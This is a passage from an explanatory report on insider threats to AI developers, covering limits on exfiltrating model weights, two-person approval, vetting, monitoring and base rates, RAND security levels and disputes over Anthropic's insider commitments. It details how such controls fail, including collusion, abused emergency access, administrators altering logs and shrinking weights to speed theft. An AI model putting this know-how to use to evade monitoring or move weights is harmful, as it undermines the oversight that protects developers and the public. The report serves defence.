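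The delay helps only if somebody notices the transfer in time. xAI says it found the copying of its files after 17 days, by which point a thief limited to this rate could have finished taking a one-terabyte file. The AI Security Institute noticed unusual traffic from its agents after about three days, when roughly a quarter of such a file would have been taken. A developer can choose a limit to suit its response time. At a tenth of a megabyte a second, the same transfer would take almost four months.

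The limit has to apply to all routes combined. A thief with ten connections, each allowed one megabyte a second, would need little more than a day to take the file. Thieves can also shrink the file by storing each parameter less precisely, often with only some loss in the model's quality. Shrinking it to a quarter of its size would cut the time over one connection from 11.6 days to 2.9.

A tight limit also has to leave room for customers. If 10,000 people each receive 100 bytes of text a second from a model, they use the whole megabyte. A developer therefore can't apply one low limit to the entire company. It could instead put the machines that hold the weights behind a narrow gateway that passes only short text replies, and monitor that gateway closely. Barrett and colleagues describe similar gateways at Google, which can restrict dangerous commands, limit how often people use them and keep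 more detailed records. They also recommend building the limiter separately from the system it restrains, so that one fault is less likely to disable both.

Network limits don't stop someone from carrying data out on a disk. A pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte, so the developer also needs to control removable media and prevent anyone from being alone with the servers.

They also give little protection to small files. If each of the 2,000 or so pages that Linwei Ding copied from Google took up 100 kilobytes, they would total about 200 megabytes and take a little over three minutes to transfer out. Source code, passwords and descriptions of training methods are similarly easy to move. The group that reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview did not need to copy the model.

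### How these controls fail

Two-person approval most commonly fails because the second person approves requests without reading them. Suppose a requester has a 0.02 chance of being compromised, and a careless approver accepts 90% of bad requests. The chance that a bad request succeeds is then 0.02 × 0.9, or 0.018, which is almost as high as the 0.02 chance with no approver. An approver who sees 50 honest requests a day will find it hard to keep reading them carefully.

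Some approvers read the request but don't feel able to refuse. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an engineer who has doubts about a request from a manager, or from someone standing over their desk. If staff can't say no, they write, the system "is of little value". They suggest letting approvers refer a decision to a security team afterwards, and having someone independent audit a share of all approvals. A developer could also occasionally send approvers a bad request to test whether they reject it, and praise those who do. Requiring fewer approvals would also help, because each one would get more attention.

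Collusion is harder to prevent, because two people who trust each other may agree to break the rule. The Navy spy John Walker recruited his brother, his son and a friend. Choosing approvers at random from a larger group makes it harder to arrange an accomplice in advance, as long as the requester can't keep asking until an accomplice is chosen. But a determined group can defeat any quorum, and requiring more approvers makes lockouts more likely.

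Every organisation also needs a way to bypass its own controls in case the approval system breaks. Engineers call this "breakglass" access. An attacker who can use it, or can persuade someone else that there is an emergency, avoids the usual checks. Barrett and colleagues would restrict it to a small team, allow the most powerful version only from particular secure rooms, monitor every use and test it regularly. Some Google teams review the past week's uses together, since a colleague can tell when someone had no good reason for what they did. If people use the bypass every day, an attacker's use is easy to miss.

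The U.S. Air Force instruction has a similarly narrow exception, which allows staff to depart from the two-person rule if an emergency threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. A war exercise doesn't count as an emergency. At an AI developer, a product launch or pressure from an impatient customer shouldn't count either.

The people who run the controls can defeat them most easily. Administrators can often alter the logs that record their own actions, according to Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013). An administrator might also lower the required number of approvers from two to one, add a false approver, or reset a colleague's login and use that account to approve their own request. In the last two cases, the system would still show two approvals.

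The U.S. military limits what one person can do by separating roles. A 2013 Air Force instruction bars the people who store tamper-evident seals from installing them, so that no one person can open a weapon and secretly replace its seal. A current Department of Defense directive bars staff with Sigma 14 clearance from two-person teams that could get access to a weapon. That clearance covers information about how someone might bypass a weapon's controls.

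An AI developer can apply the same principle by sending its logs to a system that the administrators can't change, and by requiring a quorum to change who the approvers are or how many must agree. It should control resets of the approvers' accounts just as strictly.

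## Vetting, supporting and monitoring staff

Even with quorums and narrow permissions, some people have a lot of access, because somebody has to train the models and approve the requests. Employers therefore also vet new hires, watch staff for signs of trouble and revoke people's access when they leave. Evidence is much better on how these measures fail than on how many insiders they catch.

### Background checks

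A background check can catch an invented work history, a criminal record, heavy debts or hidden ties to a foreign government. It probably also deters some people who would fail it, though nobody can count them. But it can't show whether an applicant will later decide to give up access.

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) studied failures at nuclear sites, armies, intelligence agencies, banks and other guarded institutions, and found that managers often put too much trust in staff who had passed a background check. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, had worked there for many years. In many thefts from other guarded sites, the employee showed no sign of dishonesty until long after joining. Background checks also don't prevent coercion. The Northern Bank gang forced employees to help by threatening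 their families.

The US government used to check for later changes by reinvestigating people every five or ten years. It has now largely replaced this with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search official and commercial records and send an alert when something new appears, such as an arrest. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) cites a Defense Department estimate that the department now learns of potentially adverse information three years sooner, on average, for people with Top Secret clearances and seven years sooner for those with Secret clearances.

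That is a large gain in speed, but it doesn't measure how many spies are caught. Most adverse information has nothing to do with espionage, and a recruited insider who spends carefully may never generate any. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Report Says Trusted Workforce 2.0 Caused Enhancements, Challenges* reports that agencies surveyed by Congress's auditors credited continuous vetting with reducing risk and saving money. However, agencies can't easily know how much harm they have avoided.

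Continuous vetting also requires people to investigate its alerts. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) puts enrolment at 78% of the people the government plans to cover. It also shows that the main investigating agency's caseload rose from 101,000 to 121,000 in one quarter, partly because of follow-up on alerts. The council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

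An AI developer could buy a smaller version of this service, with its employees' consent. It would have to protect the results well, because a file listing each engineer's debts and troubles would be very useful to a blackmailer. In 2015, hackers stole personal data from millions of the US government's background investigation records.

### The Personnel Reliability Program

The US military goes further with people who work with nuclear weapons, the materials inside them or the systems for commanding them. Its Personnel Reliability Program looks for mental stability and alertness, technical competence, and reliability, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025).

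The military accepts that no test can prove someone reliable. A certifying official therefore reviews each person's records and training before they start nuclear duties, and supervisors and fellow workers must keep evaluating them afterwards. The official can temporarily remove someone from those duties because of illness, a family crisis or a new medicine, without accusing them of anything. Temporary removal is probably the part most worth copying. If an AI developer routinely pauses access to model weights for ordinary reasons, a pause is only weak evidence of dishonesty, and people have less reason to hide a problem.

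Nobody is known to have stolen an American nuclear weapon, but the weapons also have guards, locks and two-person rules, so the record doesn't show how much the reliability programme contributes. The programme doesn't guarantee good conduct. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of missile launch officers at a base in Montana, all in jobs that required certification under the programme, had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating.

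Outside reviewers told the Pentagon the same year that the programme had become a heavy administrative burden and made staff feel under suspicion. A programme that relies on staff to admit problems can work only if they believe that doing so won't end their careers. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* compares the Air Force's original and revised requirements.

### The warnings about Bruce Ivins

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. He died in July 2008, apparently by suicide, after learning that prosecutors planned to charge him, so no court tested the case. Scientists who later reviewed the genetic evidence for the National Academy of Sciences thought the FBI had overstated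 it. But the failures in vetting Ivins are clear whether or not he sent the letters.

The laboratory hired him in 1980. About a year earlier, he had revealed to a psychiatrist a dangerous side that his colleagues didn't see. To them he seemed a harmless eccentric who juggled at children's parties and wrote poems for departing coworkers. He left his psychiatric history off his annual medical forms, but he gave the psychiatrist's name on other disclosure forms and signed several waivers that would have let investigators read his records. According to CBS News' *Panel*, an Associated Press report on a court-ordered review, investigators didn't interview the psychiatrist or read the records.

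The Army gave Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the anthrax letters. It took away his access to the strain used in them only in November 2007, after the FBI had raided his house. Many colleagues saw him deteriorate in the last months of his career, when he once had a black eye from a drunken fall, but they didn't report it. A counsellor outside the laboratory gave the warning that finally had an effect, telling the police in July 2008 that Ivins had threatened to kill people. According to Lawfare, the reviewers believed that only his commitment to hospital prevented a mass shooting.

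The reviewers concluded that Ivins's psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a clearance, and so from working with anthrax, if investigators had known about it. The reviewers had hindsight and hundreds of pages of sealed medical records, and their chairman had advised the FBI on the case. An investigator in 1980 would have had to pick Ivins out from the many people who see a psychiatrist and never harm anyone. Still, it was not much to expect an investigator to follow up a name that Ivins himself had supplied.

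A rule that bars anyone with a psychiatric history would encourage people to avoid treatment or lie about it. The US government has moved in the opposite direction, and the Performance Accountability Council says its new questionnaire asks about only the most serious mental illnesses.

### Why colleagues stay silent

Colleagues can notice things that no record contains, such as a recorder behind a television, but they can be slow to report them. Bunn and Sagan describe Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who defended suicide bombing in front of his peers and supervisors for years before he shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Removing an officer took a lot of work, the Army was short of psychiatrists, and Hasan was about to transfer to another base anyway. Some officers also feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look discriminatory. His written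 evaluations stayed positive, so when the FBI intercepted his emails to a suspected terrorist, an official who checked the evaluations found nothing wrong. Two FBI-led offices each thought the other was watching him.

At five American nuclear plants, a labourer named Sharif Mobley called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. The plants required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of the union members did. Mobley was later arrested in Yemen over alleged involvement with al-Qaeda.

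The largest research effort on such warnings is at CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has collected insider cases for more than 20 years. Its *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (2006) traces this work to a joint study with the US Secret Service. Bunn and Sagan cite CERT's cases of computer sabotage at critical infrastructure, in which 97% of the insiders had already worried a supervisor or coworker and the organisations had ignored the signs. In 92% of the cases, the sabotage followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, dispute or demotion.

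These percentages, like the figures behind the critical-path model, cover only people who offended, so they don't show how many harmless colleagues would have prompted the same report.

Employers can get more useful reports by asking staff to report only behaviour with an obvious link to security. Researchers at PERSEREC, the Defense Department's personnel security centre, found that staff disliked informing on a colleague's drinking or money troubles but were more willing to report security-related behaviour, and drew up a short list of it. An AI developer's list might include asking for someone else's login, looking for weights unrelated to one's work or switching off a log. Staff will also report more if they hear what happened afterwards and know that a report leads first to a few questions, rather than to the colleague's dismissal.

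### Doel-4 and the value of a record

On 5 August 2014, someone at the Doel nuclear power station in Belgium manually opened a valve designed to drain lubricating oil quickly from the Doel-4 reactor's steam turbine into an emergency tank during a fire. There was no fire, and nobody had ordered the valve opened. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* reports that about 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes.

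Without oil, the 1,700-tonne turbine in the non-nuclear part of the plant was severely damaged before the plant shut down automatically. AFP's *Drone spotted over Belgium nuclear plant* (2014) gives the repair cost as €30 million and the time out of service as four and a half months.

Investigators looked into terrorism and found other suspicious acts, including locks filled with glue. They concluded that an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area had opened the valve. But there were no cameras near it, and the entry badge system was poor. One witness described a white man in dark clothing and glasses, but nobody could identify him. The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports that the investigating magistrate closed the inquiry after seven years without charging anyone.

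After the sabotage, the plant's operator, Electrabel, added many cameras and extra locks and closed some areas to staff. It also began requiring at least two people to be present in strategic areas, a rule that might have prevented the sabotage. Cameras might only have shown who did it, but that would still have mattered to everyone else with access to the area, who remained under suspicion for years. Electrabel's *Doel 4* mentions psychological and social consequences for the staff as well as the financial damage.

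Activity logs on a computer system record who opened a file, how much they copied and where they sent it. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) recommended logging what employees do online and taking extra care with system administrators. Logs helped Google and xAI trace copying, or alleged copying, after it had happened.

The best evidence that monitoring also deters theft comes from restaurants. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiting staff. Detected theft fell by about 22%, and revenue rose by about 7%, apparently because staff who stole less put more effort into serving customers. Those thefts were small and frequent, so the software had plenty of data and staff soon knew it worked. Someone who plans to steal model weights once, for a large payment,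 may be harder to deter.

An insider can also learn how the monitoring works. Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his name to find out whether anyone was investigating him. Bunn and Sagan recommend especially close review of the people who know most about an organisation's defences against insiders.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose an AI developer has 3,000 staff, of whom 3 are compromised. It installs a monitor that flags 90% of compromised people and 1% of everyone else. On average, the monitor will flag 2.7 of the compromised staff and about 30 of the 2,997 others, so only about 8% of the people it flags will be compromised.

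The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the chance that a person is compromised once the monitor has flagged them. The rule takes the chance that a random employee is both compromised and flagged, and divides it by the chance that a random employee is flagged for any reason:

(0.9 × 0.001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.083

The answer is low because the base rate is low: only one in a thousand staff is compromised here. The same arithmetic applies to warning signs at work. If 97% of saboteurs worry a colleague at some point, but so do 10% of ordinary staff, about 303 of the 3,000 staff will cause concern, and only 1% of those 303 will be compromised.

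An alert that is right 8% of the time is still useful. Someone it flags is about 80 times as likely to be compromised as a random colleague, and a small team could quietly look into 33 cases in a year. But such an alert would be a very poor basis for dismissing anyone, because 92% of the people flagged would not be compromised.

The number of false alerts depends on the period the 1% covers. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of innocent staff each day, it produces about 30 false alerts a day, or about 7,500 in a working year. To produce only 30 a year, it could be wrong in only about one of every 25,000 daily checks.

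Polygraph tests have the same problem. A polygraph measures physical reactions such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions, and the US government uses it to screen people for secret work. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculated the results if 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, took a test assumed to be more accurate than the evidence supports. The share of spies is again one in a thousand, so the results are directly comparable with the monitor's.

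| Method | Innocent people flagged | Compromised people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, 3,000 staff | About 30 | 2.7 of 3 | 8% |
| Polygraph set to catch most spies, 10,000 staff | 1,598 | 8 of 10 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph set to avoid false alarms, 10,000 staff | 39 | 2 of 10 | 5% |

No setting solves the problem. The first polygraph setting flags about one loyal employee in six, and the second misses most of the spies. The council judged both results unacceptable for the nuclear laboratories that had prompted its review.

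The council based its estimates of accuracy on 57 studies, nearly all about lying over a specific incident, usually a mock crime. Screening questions are vaguer, such as whether someone has ever revealed a secret, so screening is almost certainly less accurate. Spies may also learn to control their reactions. Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests, and Hanssen avoided jobs that would have required one. The council accepted that polygraphs might deter some people and prompt others to confess, but only if people believe the test works. The Energy Department later cut its screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. US law bars most private employers from using polygraphs to screen staff.

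Doctors only occasionally screen for a very rare disease with an imperfect test, and when they do, either the test is far more accurate than the polygraph seems to be or they have a better test to follow it. The council found no such follow-up for the polygraph, but an AI developer may have one for its monitor. If a second check has the same error rates as the first and their mistakes are unrelated, about 89% of the people flagged by both are compromised. In practice the mistakes will often be related. An engineer rushing to finish a training run might work at night, copy large files and ask for extra access, setting off several alarms for one innocent reason. A better follow-up is to have someone ask the engineer's team what the work was for.

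Too many false alarms can also make guards ignore real ones. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several detectors, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking alarms had been broken for months. Guards inside the storage building took the protesters' hammering on its wall for construction work, and no one responded until it had gone on for some time.

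Monitoring can limit false alarms by looking for acts that honest staff almost never commit. Many honest staff work late, but hardly any copy a complete set of model weights to a personal account. An alert for such copying could be right most of the time even if compromised staff are extremely rare.

### Detectors tested on invented employees

Companies rarely share records of real insider attacks, so researchers usually test detection software on synthetic data. The most popular dataset, from CERT, contains the logins, emails, web visits and file copying of simulated employees. In one widely used version, 70 of the 1,000 employees are malicious. The monitor described above would flag 63 of them and about 9 innocent colleagues, so about 87% of its alerts would be right. With the same error rates, 8% of its alerts were right when 3 people in 3,000 were compromised.

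The simulated attackers also follow a small number of scripts, and the innocent employees behave more regularly than real ones, so software can score well by learning the simulation's quirks. For Chimera, a 2025 project, Yu and colleagues had AI agents play the staff of a technology company, a financial firm and a medical institution, with 15 types of insider attack mixed into the ordinary work. They tested existing detectors using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct. The detectors averaged 0.83 on the new data, compared with 0.99 on CERT's.

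Chimera's employees are also invented, so the 0.83 score is no better at predicting how a detector would perform at a real company. But the drop shows that a near-perfect score on the CERT data may reflect the data more than the detector's ability. Real insiders also adapt. According to xAI, Xuechen Li renamed files and deleted logs.

A developer can run a detector on its own logs for a few months without acting on the results, and count the false alarms. It can then ask a trusted employee to stage a theft without warning the monitoring team. One staged theft isn't enough to estimate the detection rate reliably, but it might reveal problems such as alerts going unread at night.

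### Supportive management

Since so many saboteurs had a grievance, an employer might prevent more harm by treating people well than by watching them more closely. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on 35 years of research at PERSEREC and elsewhere, also argues for focusing more on people and less on purely technical fixes.

In 2016 a CERT team led by Andrew Moore examined a few known incidents and surveyed a small group of organisations that run insider threat programmes. The survey covered how engaged staff were in their work, how connected they felt to colleagues, and how far they believed the organisation valued them and cared about their wellbeing. Organisations where staff felt more supported tended to report less misbehaviour by insiders.

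That evidence is encouraging but weak. The sample was small, and the respondents ran the security programmes, so they may have misjudged how other staff felt. Causation could also run the other way, because an employer that has just suffered a theft may become stricter and make its staff feel less trusted. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned some teams to better management and then counted insider incidents, and serious incidents are so rare that such a trial would need a huge number of teams.

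Bunn and Sagan think the remedies for disgruntlement are fairly cheap. They suggest complaint procedures that lead to visible action, praise for good work, and dealing with managers who bully. They also say nobody knows how much disgruntlement adds to the risk of the most serious acts, such as stealing nuclear material. Kind managers wouldn't have stopped someone like Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba out of conviction. But employers have other good reasons to treat staff well, and people who trust their manager are more likely to report a strange phone call.

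### When someone leaves

Sudhish Ramesh resigned from Cisco in April 2018. Five months later he got into the company's cloud systems and deleted 456 virtual machines, which shut down more than 16,000 customer accounts for its Webex Teams service for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million on repairs and refunded more than $1 million to customers. A court sentenced him to two years in prison.

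Closing people's accounts promptly when they leave prevents damage by former staff, and does not require predicting who is dangerous. However, it is difficult to find all the access a person had. An engineer may have session tokens that still work, keys stored in a script, passwords shared with a team and an account at a supplier. A developer that issues all access through one system can withdraw it at once, but must also replace any shared secrets the person knew. The same steps are needed when contractors leave, and the developer has to rely on the contractor's employer to report the departure.

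Withdrawing access doesn't recover files the person has already taken. CERT found that more than half of the insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within about a month of leaving. Li allegedly copied xAI's files three days before he resigned. When someone gives notice, a developer should therefore review their activity over the previous weeks and monitor it until they leave. Focusing on leavers also raises the share of alerts that are right. Suppose that 60 of the 3,000 staff leave in a given period, and that one of the 3 compromised people is among them. The monitor would flag 0.9 compromised leavers and 0.6 innocent ones on average, so 60% of its alerts would be right.

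Linwei Ding started copying files about 19 months before he resigned, so a review of just his last month would have caught only part of the copying. But treating every departing employee as a thief gives people a reason to copy what they want before they resign, if they expect to lose access the moment they do.

### Loss of trust

Monitoring often causes resentment, which employers are trying to avoid. Thiel and colleagues (2022) found that monitored American workers admitted to more rule-breaking than unmonitored ones. This could be because employers monitor more where there is more misconduct, so the researchers also ran an experiment. People who were told they were being monitored cheated more on a task, apparently because they felt less responsible for their conduct. The effect was weaker when people thought they were being treated fairly.

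Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples from research on electronic monitoring and found that monitored workers performed no better and were slightly more stressed. Most of this research is about monitoring how hard people work. Staff might be much less bothered by a record of who opens the model weights.

Defenders of monitoring point out that bank staff and casino dealers accept cameras as part of the job, and that good records of activity can clear the innocent, as they might have done at Doel. Both arguments support logging access to the most valuable systems, but not reading private messages or taking screenshots all day. A developer can reduce the harm by telling staff exactly what it records, deleting routine logs after a set period and hiding names from analysts until an alert justifies a closer look. It could also require two people, one of them outside the security team,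 to approve opening a named person's records.

### Suspicion by nationality

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to prosecute the theft of trade secrets and technology for China's benefit. By late 2021 it had become at least as well known for cases against academics accused of hiding Chinese funding or appointments. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and 148 defendants that December. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted about a quarter. In one case, agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all charges a year later.

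The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had found that genuine security concerns rather than bias lay behind the cases, but that the initiative had helped create a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. In a survey of about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent in the United States, around six in ten had thought about leaving the country. The respondents chose to take part, so worried people may be overrepresented. But an AI developer that drove such people away would lose many of its best researchers, who might then join the rivals it fears.

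Nationality is a poor way to detect compromised staff, even if the risk is very uneven. Supporters of closer scrutiny can point out that the Chinese government does recruit researchers abroad and can put pressure on relatives at home. But suppose that 300 of the 3,000 staff come from one country and that 2 of the 3 compromised people are among them. Their rate is then 18 times everyone else's, yet suspecting all 300 would still be wrong in 298 cases and would miss the third compromised person.

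The case of Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, shows the damage an accusation can do. Prosecutors charged him in 1999 with mishandling nuclear secrets amid claims that he had spied for China. He spent nine months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to a single count, and the judge apologised to him. Bunn and Sagan note that nobody proved the spying in court. By Lee's own account, he had taken classified files home as a backup, to make consulting easier after he left the laboratory, which is a serious security breach whatever the person's origins.

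A developer can therefore apply the same rules to everyone with the same access and investigate acts rather than backgrounds. Rules about conduct would also have helped the officers who hesitated over Hasan, because they could have reported what he said without judging his religion. If an employee has relatives in a country that might threaten them, the developer shouldn't treat that as evidence of disloyalty.

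### Whistleblowers

Employers can use the logs that help them catch thieves to identify staff who spoke to a journalist or a regulator. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers. He also said a major reason for his dismissal was a memo he had sent to the board, warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed him for raising concerns. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, but other employees may have concluded that warning the board was risky.

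Employers can reply that some leaks do real damage, and that copying files for a journalist looks the same in the logs as copying them for a rival. This is a reason to give people a way to raise concerns without copying anything. A developer can exempt contact with regulators, lawyers and an independent complaints office from monitoring. It can forbid its security team from searching for the source of a complaint, and have someone outside management review any investigation of an employee who has recently made one. Executives shouldn't be able to order a log search on their own, because the complaint may be about them.

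## What AI developers have promised and what laws require

Several AI developers measure their security plans against a five-step scale from RAND, an American research organisation. For its report on securing model weights, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. Only two of the 32 specialised in insider threats, so the scale draws much more on computer security than on the study of people.

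### Attack routes and security levels

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights and puts five of them under human intelligence. An attacker can bribe or persuade an employee, threaten one, or train someone to apply for a job at the company. An attacker can also gain leverage over the company itself, for example by investing in it and pressing it to work with a partner that then receives legitimate access. Finally, the company's leaders can agree to provide the access. Two-person control offers little protection in the last two cases, because the people approving the access are doing what the company wants.

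Other routes also involve people. RAND lists deceptive phone calls and emails under stolen credentials, and vendors with access under supply chains. The experts disagreed widely about how feasible the human intelligence routes are, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

Each security level describes the attackers that a system should be able to stop. A system at SL1 should stop amateurs, and one at SL2 should stop most professional hackers who attack opportunistically. Neither level covers insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. SL3 adds criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. A system at SL4 should stop most standard operations by the world's leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, and one at SL5 should stop the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities.

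RAND doesn't describe separate types of insider for SL4 and SL5. But intelligence agencies recruit, threaten and plant staff, so a system at those levels has to withstand state-backed insiders. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Insiders it should withstand | Main personnel measures | Main access measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Employees acting alone or for criminals or industrial spies | Background checks for everyone; screening every six months for those with access to weights or sensitive systems; training in how to report an approach | No direct reading of the weights; two approvals for changes to sensitive code; at most 20 people able to copy the weights |
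| SL4 | Insiders helping a state in a standard operation | A reliability programme like the one for nuclear weapons staff; occasional integrity tests; vetting of investors | Hardware limits on outgoing data; no one or two people able to reach the machines without further approval; a 24-hour wait before code changes |
| SL5 | Insiders helping a leading state in a top-priority operation | Physical protection and counterintelligence support for executives and staff with sensitive access | Nobody alone with the system; weights on an isolated network or inside special hardware; no way to recover a lost key |

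The personal protection at SL5 is RAND's most direct answer to coercion. To guard against dishonest executives, SL4 also has developers tell staff how to alert an outside body, such as the FBI, if they suspect illegitimate access involving a senior official. SL5's rule on lost keys removes a recovery process that an attacker could exploit, but it risks the kind of lockout that spoiled the cryptographers' election.

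RAND's suggested limits on how much data researchers can take out need more work, because its two examples can conflict. At SL3, one option is to let researchers run any code on the weights but cap the output, perhaps at 1% of the weights' size a year, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month, or 12 gigabytes a year. With 50 researchers, the quotas would total 600 gigabytes a year, which is within the 1% cap only if the model takes up at least 60 terabytes. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could remove a terabyte in 20 months.

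RAND also says a developer may tell staff that it will aggressively prosecute any tampering with sensitive files, deliberate or negligent. This could deter someone thinking of selling access, but like any harsher penalty, it could also discourage reporting and help a blackmailer. A developer could avoid much of this problem by limiting the warning to deliberate acts.

The levels are based on expert judgment, and RAND describes them as a rough guide rather than a standard for certifying companies. Nobody has shown by experiment that a developer with every SL3 measure would stop a bribed engineer. The scale is more useful for finding gaps. For example, a company with excellent network security but no insider programme has not reached SL3.

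### Protecting ideas as well as weights

Training methods are easier to take than model weights because an engineer can memorize them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to such methods and identifies 44 ways to obtain them. The methods are valuable because they save computing power. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance.

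Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that attackers of every class, including amateurs, could readily exploit weaknesses in a developer's staff and procedures. An employee might reveal a method in casual conversation or a conference talk without meaning to help an attacker. Hardware keys and limits on outgoing data don't prevent such disclosures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that few people know a whole method. Formal insider programmes begin at the third of their five security levels. At the top two, a developer might have to restrict where its researchers travel and whom they talk to.

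The SL5 Task Force is trying to make SL5, the top level of RAND's original scale, something a developer could build. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group plans to produce, among other things, a draft technical standard, working prototypes and proposals for joint research with the US government. It wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware.

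The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is meant to withstand state operations with budgets of up to $1 billion. It covers personnel, networks, buildings, machines and supply chains, but lists the vetting of personnel among its open questions. This is a serious gap, because attackers with that much money could outbid any employer.

### Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the original policy committed the company to introducing stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability. One set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), includes protection against the theft of model weights. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*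 (2025).

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote about which insiders the standard had to stop. The policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

Anthropic's term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because it refers to access rather than skill. It meant anyone who had lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access. A basic insider had neither. An engineer who worked with the weights every day was a sophisticated insider, even if they were careless and would believe any caller who claimed to be from the IT department. The standard covered basic insiders but excluded sophisticated ones, whose compromise would matter most.

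The policy also left unclear whether it covered a criminal gang bribing or threatening an engineer who had access to the weights. It promised strong protection against organised criminals, but the engineer, as an insider, would be out of scope.

A critic argued that the late change suggested Anthropic could not meet the earlier wording, though the critic also thought other companies' security commitments were worse. The timing raises that question but doesn't prove that Anthropic was out of compliance. Anthropic defended the limited standard by arguing that models at this level mainly increased the danger from individuals and small groups, who would struggle to recruit a well-placed engineer. That argument is reasonable for a lone terrorist, but less so for a criminal gang that could steal the weights and sell them.

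### The dispute over cloud providers

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, accused Anthropic of failing to meet even the narrower standard in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He pointed out that the policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude in their data centres, so they physically control machines that hold its weights. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, he argued, that company's experts could probably extract the weights.

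Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. According to Habryka's summary of a later message, Clinton said the May 2025 change addressed the concern.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, argued that the threat was out of scope because people at a cloud provider could count as sophisticated insiders. He cited CISA's definition of an insider, which is not limited to employees. He also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft.

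Habryka replied that hardly anyone reading the policy would take "insider" to include a rival company's executives. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading could cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. But the policy's definition referred to access to the systems that process the weights, which many more people could have.

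Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year, but offered no data for the figure. He also said that accepting this risk might be sensible, as long as the policy was explicit about it. He eventually conceded that Anthropic's reading was "not wholly inconsistent", and Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording.

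Karnofsky's definition is normal in security work, but the policy listed "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, so Habryka's reading was natural too. The exchange didn't establish whether a cloud provider could take the weights, because no independent inspector reported on the data centres. Five months later, outsiders reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor, which showed that access at other companies is a practical concern.

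### What changed in 2026

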